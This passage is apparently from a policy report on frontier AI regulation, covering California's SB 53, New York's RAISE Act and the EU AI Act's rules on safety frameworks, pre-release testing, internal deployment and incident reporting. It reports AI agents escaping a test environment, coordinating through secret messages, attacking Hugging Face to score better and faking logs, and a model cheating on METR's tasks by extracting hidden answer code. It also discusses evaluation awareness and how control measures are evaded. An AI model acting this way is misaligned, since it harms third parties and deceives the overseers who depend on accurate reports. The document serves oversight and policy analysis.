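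The wording of the Frontier Governance Framework partly supports each side. In it, OpenAI says it currently estimates the risk of loss of control, reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. This supports the Midas Project. But OpenAI doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers, and it uses them only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and sets out none for harmful manipulation. The commitment Forlini describes, to assign every new model a tier in all four categories, is somewhat stronger than the text.

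OpenAI could also argue that it published some relevant details. In Astra's system card, it reported that the model was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls. A court might accept this as part of a loss-of-control assessment, but the comparison doesn't establish which of the three tiers Astra belongs in.

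If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, the dispute is only about how much it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it may have released three models without the review it had said it carries out, which would be more serious. The system cards don't show whether it assigned them, and outsiders can't see OpenAI's internal records.

### What the attorney general has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but not over these allegations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. His announcement, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), adds that the department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California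 laws.

Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

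If Bonta wins on this point, companies could be liable for misleading safety promises, even those made outside their SB 53 frameworks. That would make it less useful to keep ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. But a win wouldn't decide whether OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra.

### The four tests for safety frameworks

As of late 2026, large developers clearly must have a framework, but it is not always clear when a particular promise in it applies. GPT-5.3-Codex is the best example of this ambiguity. Unlike a company confused by a statute, a developer can remove the ambiguity itself by writing its framework more precisely.

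Developers have an accepted method for keeping promises about procedure, such as promises to publish a changelog or get a committee's approval before release. Promises that depend on what a model can do are harder to keep because they require tests that accurately measure the model's capabilities.

Developers have a strong incentive to break a specific promise when keeping it would delay an important release, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and a delay could cost a leading developer more. They probably have an even stronger incentive to write vague promises, because these are legal and cost almost nothing.

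Outsiders can compare a framework with a system card, or with an earlier version of the framework if someone has kept it, but they can't check safeguards or assessments that a company doesn't disclose. Even Attorney General Bonta has had difficulty, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. Illinois' auditors should be able to see more from 2028, but they will still check each company against promises it wrote itself.

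## Can testing before release be required and relied on?

A law can require developers to test a model before release, as the EU's AI Act does for the largest models, but it is harder to rely on the results. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can probably do the same elsewhere, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out.

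### Running a test, reporting it and showing that a model is safe

A law can require a developer to run some test, to report the result truthfully, or to show that the model is safe enough to release. Each duty is harder to carry out than the one before it.

Northgate, the invented developer, could run a test this week. Its staff would put 300 virology questions to the model and count the right answers. They need expertise and computing time, but a company that has just trained a frontier model has both. (Some tests are riskier to run than this, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.)

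Reporting the result truthfully is harder because the score depends on how the staff ran the test. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of getting each question right on a single attempt. If the staff give it five independent attempts and count a question as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 67%

Northgate could truthfully publish either 20% or 67%. The higher figure is more relevant if a user could recognise the right answer among the five attempts, and the lower one if not. Readers can't interpret the score or compare it with another company's unless they know how many attempts the model had.

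To show that the model is safe enough, Northgate has to infer from tests how it will behave in all its use after release. Suppose its staff make 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such requests. If users then made a million dangerous requests, the result would still be consistent with almost 3,000 harmful answers. The staff could lower that limit by testing more, but the calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model treats both the same way. Somebody would also have to decide how many harmful answers are acceptable, because a test can't measure that.

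| Duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Run some test | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| Report the result truthfully | To the AI Office | In a public summary |
| Show that the model is safe enough | The provider must judge whether the risk is acceptable, using its own criteria | No |

### What the EU and the states demand

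The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the AI Act's short instruction to evaluate models into a procedure. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute.

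The Code requires signatories to test thoroughly, which includes elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, summarises the elicitation rules in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers must use methods that are at least state of the art and match what potential misusers could do. They might give the model better instructions, more computing power or extra tools, or fine-tune it for the task. The institute found some developers already doing this, for example by reporting five-attempt scores in weapons tests.

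The Code also asks for independent outside evaluators. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can avoid this only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal if qualified evaluators are scarce. Industry lobbyists objected to the requirement during drafting because the AI Act accepts either internal or external testing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the signatory reports the results in a Model Report, which it must submit before release.

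CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the act. But the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A provider could therefore run every test in the Code and still face a dispute with the Commission over whether it had tested enough.

As enacted, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers choose their own tests and outside assessors. The summaries a large developer publishes with a model must include "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required third-party assessments, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

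A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what it has removed and keep the full text for five years. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same provisions. A developer can choose an easy test, but both states also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it can't lie about the result. This makes truthful reporting the most demanding testing duty in American law.

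### What access outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators mostly work by agreement with the companies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. In its report, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer restrictions
- the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem
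- a guide to setting the model up
- answers to written questions about risk
- information about incidents inside the company

This is much more than an ordinary customer gets. Evaluators can look in the raw chain of thought for signs that the model is trying to deceive them.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant only to catch confidential information and didn't change the report's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

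Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI also let British and American government testers examine non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Such cooperation can make models safer, but a company that expected bad results could decline to take part.

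### Why a low score is weak evidence

A dangerous-capability test begins with a particular harm, such as a novice producing a pathogen. Testers can't let the model assist in a real attack, so they choose safer tasks that need similar knowledge, such as planning a harmless laboratory procedure. They decide in advance what score would be worrying, often by comparing the model with human experts. Then they try to get the model to perform as well as it can, and check whether its score reaches that threshold.

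A low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. A model might fail with one set of instructions and succeed with another, or need a tool that nobody gave it. The Code's rules on elicitation address this problem but can't remove it, because many more people can look for ways to use a model after its release, and they have much longer to do so.

Companies are also in a hurry. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. Some weaknesses evidently take longer than a day to find, though the two tasks were different, so his findings don't show that Anthropic's day of testing missed anything. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE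 Act sets a minimum time for testing.

A more difficult problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A test may contain clues, such as an unrealistic company name or an overly neat task. If the model behaves more cautiously when it notices them, the testers learn little about how it behaves with customers. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Testers can make their tests more realistic and read the model's chain of thought for signs of suspicion, but the chain of thought may not include everything that affects the model's behaviour.

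Tests can also become too easy to show how far a model's abilities extend. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 for this sort of reason. It more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, but only to 31. A developer that wants to show its model can't do a month of independent work needs much longer tasks, which are expensive to build and to try out on people.

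Developers can still use an inconclusive test if they treat it as a warning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Adding safeguards is a sensible response to weak evidence, though some users will probably lose access to harmless information.

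### One model, measured at 11 hours or 270

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one decision about scoring. To measure a model's "50% time horizon", METR tests it on software tasks of different lengths and works out the length at which it would succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need more or less time.

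GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
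|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

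None of the methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't demonstrate. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

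METR didn't regard any of the numbers as robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be correct, but a regulator that asked only whether an independent organisation had tested the model would not learn that the conclusion relied partly on the developer's own results.

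The model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Good test results are therefore hard to interpret, because the model could be either safer or better at hiding misbehaviour. METR thinks that to tell which, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, access that testing before release doesn't normally provide.

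### Can tests of behaviour verify what the laws ask for?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws increasingly call for evidence of things nobody can observe in a model's output, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model whose hidden objective doesn't show during testing produces the same record as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind can't separate the two.

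They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but they object to people treating it as better established than it is.

| Claim | Are tests of behaviour enough? |
|---|---|
| The model has a certain capability | Yes |
| Its bias or error rate stays within a stated limit | Yes |
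| It has no hidden objective | No |
| It does not deceive people | No |

Seth and Sankarapu then compare the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments seem to assume with what independent evaluators can normally examine. They judge that better access to models would let evaluators close the gap for the EU's rules on systemic risk, but that the access needed to close it for SB 53 isn't available on any scale.

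Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives is sound, but it fits SB 53 less well than they suggest. The law requires a framework, a summary of whatever assessments the developer made, and truthful statements, but it doesn't require the developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law without anyone being able to verify the underlying safety claim, and that they are concerned only with verification. They are also wrong to say that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's civil penalties, since the attorney general can seek them. Their argument about hidden objectives applies better to the EU, where a provider has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

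One argument for relying on tests before release is that regulators already approve aircraft and medical devices on the basis of tests that show only that failure is unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. They don't mention that an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it is being tested.

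Research on AI control offers a better reply. It looks for ways to use a model safely even if the model has bad objectives. A company might prevent the model from changing its own monitoring software, have a person approve important actions, and keep it away from systems where it could do serious damage. The company then needs to show that these restrictions work, and they are easier to test than a model's hidden intentions. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could contribute to and expects developers to describe their safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu's objection that control answers a different question from the one in the laws is therefore unconvincing for SB 53.

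Control has limits too. The vulnerabilities Rein found were in this sort of safeguard, and a developer can't restrict a model in the same way after publishing its weights. But the reply shows that a law can make good use of tests without relying on them to prove that a model is honest.

### Could testers look inside the model?

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add evidence about the model's internal workings. They propose three methods:

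- A linear probe is a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception.
- In activation patching, researchers alter part of that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training can show whether the training produced the pattern.

The results so far are promising. In cited work, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that 1% could be a problem when deception is rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of these would also flag 999 honest answers, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. This could still help investigators, who would have about 1,100 answers to check instead of 100,000.

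Researchers also had to know which answers were deceptive to measure these rates. A probe may do worse on kinds of deception that differ from the examples used to develop it. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe could give reproducible results without detecting the right thing, so they want the methods' results to agree with one another.

Seth and Sankarapu think a pilot could already apply probes and some patching to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, inside secure hardware that keeps the weights secret. Full patching is still a goal for models with 405 billion parameters or more. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less compute than California's SB 53 threshold, so many of the models the law covers may be too large for the full procedure. If the pilot failed, Seth and Sankarapu would want lawmakers to ask developers for more limited safety claims.

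### When the tested product differs from the one in use

Regulators who repeated Volkswagen's laboratory emissions test would have got the same good result each time, because the cars polluted less under those conditions. They needed other evidence, such as measurements on the road or information from an employee.

An AI regulator could face the same gap between the test and real use, but fraud is only one possible cause.

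| Why the model behaves differently in use | Is anyone at the company lying? | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests or submits a different model, or sets the model up to behave differently | Yes, if it presents the results as genuine | A ban on materially false or misleading statements |
| The model recognises the test | Not necessarily | An exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
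| The company changes the model after the test | Not necessarily | A new report if the model is "substantially modified" |

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can mislead the developer as much as the regulator. In the Volkswagen fraud, which Salvador graded as "blurry" in *Certified Safe*, the engineers knew what the cars would do on the road. Larger fines would discourage similar fraud but wouldn't help an honest developer find out how its model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test.

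A model can also become more capable after testing without new training, for example if a company connects it to a browser or gives it more computing power to answer each question. The Code tells signatories to account for foreseeable changes of this kind. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that a new tool doesn't modify the model.

Examining a sample of real conversations would be the closest thing to a road test. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, but customers' conversations are private and mainly visible to the developer. An evaluator could also buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat the tests without telling the company. This would catch some differences between the tested model and the released one, but it wouldn't work for an unreleased model.

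### When does the duty begin?

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Charnock and colleagues define it somewhat differently, to cover any model doing important work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's computing systems, even if customers can also use it. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development, and staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average.

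A test just before release comes too late for some of the risks of using a model inside the company beforehand. A faulty or compromised model could spoil safety research, put weaknesses into the company's software or corrupt the data used to train the next model. Its developers might also give it access to systems that no customer could reach.

Suppose Northgate finishes training a model in March, its engineers use it from April, and customers get it in October. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. Northgate therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report until October, when the model may already have written much of the code for its successor.

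| | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests during development; the later report to the AI Office describes internal use | Full risk assessment first |
| California's SB 53 | The framework must cover it; confidential risk summaries every three months | Public summary of assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As California | As California |

A large developer sends its summaries of internal risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need them. The public can't obtain them through a records request. The developer may choose a different reporting schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing. In New York, the state's new AI office has to agree to the change.

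A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so on a literal reading, a developer that made no assessment during those three months would have nothing to summarise. It would still have to follow its framework, which must describe how it assesses internal risk but might not specify how often. Under the EU's Code, the full assessment is due before a provider puts a model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company might never receive one, although the lighter tests would still apply.

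SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission for internal use, so they have less reason to hide it than they would under the licensing system Salvador considered. Salvador graded internal use a "deep" challenge for that system.

### What should developers disclose about internal use?

Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies in any detail what a report on internal use should contain, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They propose questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and who controls it. They would give priority to these:

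- What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and what would it do if it found some?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because its answer includes a number. If the share fell from 90% to 30% in a year, even a regulator who didn't understand the code would know that the company was relying much more on its models.

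Deciding when to report is difficult. In a 2026 paper that Charnock and colleagues cite, Kwon and Casper note that developers can retrain and reinstall internal systems continuously, so there may be no equivalent of a release date. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting after every significant change and at least every 90 days. A developer would then have to decide which changes were significant, and might rush its reports if it had to file them often.

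They also consider the companies' objections. A report could reveal research plans to competitors or weaknesses to attackers, and news that a company had shifted a lot of computing power to internal research might make its rivals speed up. They would address most of these risks by publishing a short summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. A harder objection to answer is that companies might avoid examining their own practices too closely if they had to disclose what they found. SB 53's duty to summarise "any assessment" could have this effect, although disclosing findings in confidence is less embarrassing.

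Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check the report, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. This seems optimistic, since the record is useful only if someone learns what really happened, which is less likely for a model that never leaves the company. Their other suggestion, outside access, is more persuasive. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to cover several companies, so this is practical when companies agree to it.

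### The four tests for testing duties

As of late 2026, the answers differ for each duty:

| | Run some test | Report it truthfully | Show that the model is safe enough | Summarise internal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger clear? | Yes in the EU; in the states it depends on the framework | Yes for a new model, less so for an update | Yes in the EU; the states have no such duty | Mostly, unless the developer has made no assessment |
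| Is there an accepted method? | Yes for many capabilities | Yes, though companies choose different settings | No, especially for deception | Only partly, because nobody has settled what to include |
| How strong is the incentive to avoid it? | Weak for a basic test, stronger for a long one | Strong if the result could delay a release | Strong | Moderate, since the summaries are confidential |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, if they take part | Partly, by repeating tests on the released model | No | Hardly at all without access to internal systems |

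Developers have little incentive to avoid basic tests because they want to know what their models can do anyway. They have less reason to pay for months of work that could only produce bad news. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state could get better answers about truthful reporting fairly soon by asking developers to state how many attempts a model had, which tools it could use, how long testing lasted and how they scored cheating. Proving that a model doesn't deceive its testers will require better science.

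## When must an incident be reported, and are the reports made?

A developer must report an incident that meets a legal definition, and California's is narrow. State officials said it did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Nobody outside government can say how often developers file reports, because as of December 2026 neither California nor the EU had published any figures.

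A notification takes four steps:

1. Someone detects that something has gone wrong.
2. The developer decides whether the event meets the legal definition.
3. The developer reports it to the right authority before the deadline.
4. The authority reads the report and acts on it.

Public debate is mostly about how long the reporting deadline should be, which affects only the third step. In the two cases below, the worst failures happened in earlier steps.

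### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds in the text enacted by the California State Legislature:

- **Weights:** someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
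- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

New York and Illinois use almost the same words.

For most of these, the damage must already have happened. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would not trigger the duty if the thief hadn't yet hurt anyone with them. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written soon after Governor Newsom signed the bill, notes that late amendments added the condition of death or injury. SB 53's section on whistleblowers defines the same phrase more broadly, so that a theft of weights counts if it damages property, but the narrower definition applies to reporting.

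Only the deception clause can work as an early warning, and it is the hardest to apply. Suppose a model at Northgate, the invented developer, deletes a line from a log to hide that it skipped a safety check. The model has deceived the company, but people could disagree about whether it has also demonstrated a greater risk of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The statute provides no way to measure that risk.

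The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". This covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One death or one badly damaged building could be enough. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only the Article 73 duty.

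### When the clock starts

The AI Act requires providers of the largest models to report incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice published by the European Commission sets deadlines for the companies that signed it, and these vary by type of harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
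| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What to report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same | The same | Serious incidents; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
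| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

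The starting point can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose Northgate's engineers notice strange log entries on 1 March 2027. By 4 March they have enough evidence to believe that a reportable incident occurred, and on 15 March a committee confirms it. In Illinois the report would be due by 7 March. The New York deadline would probably be the same, but the state's law joins its two starting points with "or", so Northgate could argue that it had until 18 March. California's SB 53 doesn't define when an incident is "discovered", so the deadline there would be 19 March if discovery means the engineers' belief, or 30 March if it means the committee's decision.

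Signatories to the EU's Code must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a disruption to critical infrastructure.

The states' 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Even a very dangerous event isn't covered if it doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, the rule might not literally apply if Northgate learned that a customer was about to release a pathogen made with its model's help, but nobody had yet fallen ill. Northgate would presumably call the police anyway. The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, which may not be the office that collects the other reports.

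Small developers have a different loophole. The duty to report covers anyone who trains a frontier model, but the penalty sections of the California and New York laws name only large developers. A smaller company that hid an incident would break the law but would not face its fine for failing to report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test inside its systems. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and left secret messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers, apparently to do better on the test. METR, which investigated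 with the AI research group Redwood Research, found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Counting from 20 July, the deadlines would have fallen as follows:

| Rule | Report due | In force in July 2026? | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
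| SB 53, imminent danger | 21 July | Yes | Only if it threatened someone's life or safety |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | No | Same definition as California |
| Illinois, 72 hours | 23 July | No, though the governor had signed it on 6 July | Same definition as California |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Yes, but without enforcement | Arguable |
| SB 53, ordinary deadline | 4 August | Yes | No, according to California |

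Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Even if New York's and Illinois' laws had been in force, they might have led to the same answer despite any shorter deadline, because they share California's definition.

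Snow was clearly right about most of the definition. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk, but the harm was far too small to meet the definition.

The deception clause is less clear. Secret messages and false logs look like deception that undermines monitoring. OpenAI could invoke the exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but it designed this one to find out how well the agents could hack, and had not told them to leave the test environment or mislead the company. OpenAI would have a better argument about the rest of the clause, since a break-in at one company, carried out to do well on a test, doesn't obviously demonstrate a greater risk of mass death. Others might reply that hundreds of agents cooperating in secret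 does demonstrate that risk.

Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. Unless OpenAI had already told his office about the false logs, he may have judged the attack without the evidence most relevant to the deception clause. SB 53 does not make the office's opinion binding on the attorney general, who alone can seek a penalty.

If the attack did qualify, the date of discovery would also be disputed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, but it limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" was an open question. Under Illinois' wording, a regulator could ask when OpenAI had enough facts to form a reasonable belief, regardless of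 the discovery date the company chose.

The EU's rules fit the attack somewhat better, because the Code mentions cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. But the AI Act's own list of harms doesn't include cyberattacks, so the AI Office might have to show that the attack seriously harmed property. Because OpenAI was testing the models internally, it could also argue that the reporting duty applies only to models on the EU market. Even a clear breach would have carried little immediate risk for OpenAI, since the Commission couldn't enforce the rules until 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

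The attack was detected late, but the main failure came at the second step, when officials decided that it didn't meet the definition. The public learned about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the incidents triggered SB 53.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a duty to report, though. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident, and SB 53 didn't cover it. Because the victim was in the EU, the incident might test the European rules better than the attack on Hugging Face.

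### The Australian Medicare case

An AI system gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The developer discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Most of the delay came before the developer discovered the incident. Discovery took between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August it happened. The developer then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline by at least a week, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if it discovered the incident on 26 August or later.

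None of the four laws in the table requires a developer to notify the Australian government, so these comparisons only show how the deadlines would work. The deadlines share a weakness, which is that they all run from when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. Even the strictest would therefore have allowed more than six weeks to pass without a report in this case. Poor monitoring also delays a company's deadlines, and a company that does no monitoring may never discover anything to report.

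SB 53's only requirement on detecting incidents is that large developers describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems covers this step in more detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the warning signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before a provider knows about the incident. The Commission therefore considers it essential for providers to track and record these signs continuously. This is good advice for developers of frontier models too, although the false logs in the Hugging Face case suggest that they need records their own agents can't alter.

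### What happens after a report

SB 53 requires California's reporting form to cover only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to its report later. An engineer could fill in this form in an hour. The hardest part would be writing the reasons, because that means committing to an interpretation of the law's definition of an incident.

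The Office of Emergency Services must then review the report. The office may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't require the office to investigate or to warn other developers, and doesn't give it the power to order a company to fix the problem, so the fourth step depends mostly on what officials choose to do.

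Members of the public can also file reports, which the office may review but doesn't have to. In principle, Hugging Face could have reported the attack before OpenAI knew about it. But it might not have been able to explain why the event qualified, because that would have required knowing whose agents were responsible and what they had done inside OpenAI.

Federal rules could change where the reports go, because California, New York and Illinois would let a developer follow an approved federal rule instead of the state's own. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. California's law doesn't require such a copy, so its emergency office could approve a federal rule and then stop receiving reports from the companies that follow it. Illinois sets the strictest condition, accepting a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

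### How many reports have regulators received?

There are no public figures on how many incidents have been reported. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal where developers and the public can submit reports, but doesn't give the number received. The EU's AI Office hasn't published a count of serious incidents involving general-purpose models. SB 53 exempts California's reports from public records requests, so journalists can't get them that way.

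California's emergency office must produce its first yearly summary by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' by the start of 2029. California's will contain only anonymised and combined information, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If the office has reviewed only one or two incidents, it may be unable to say much about them without revealing which company was involved.

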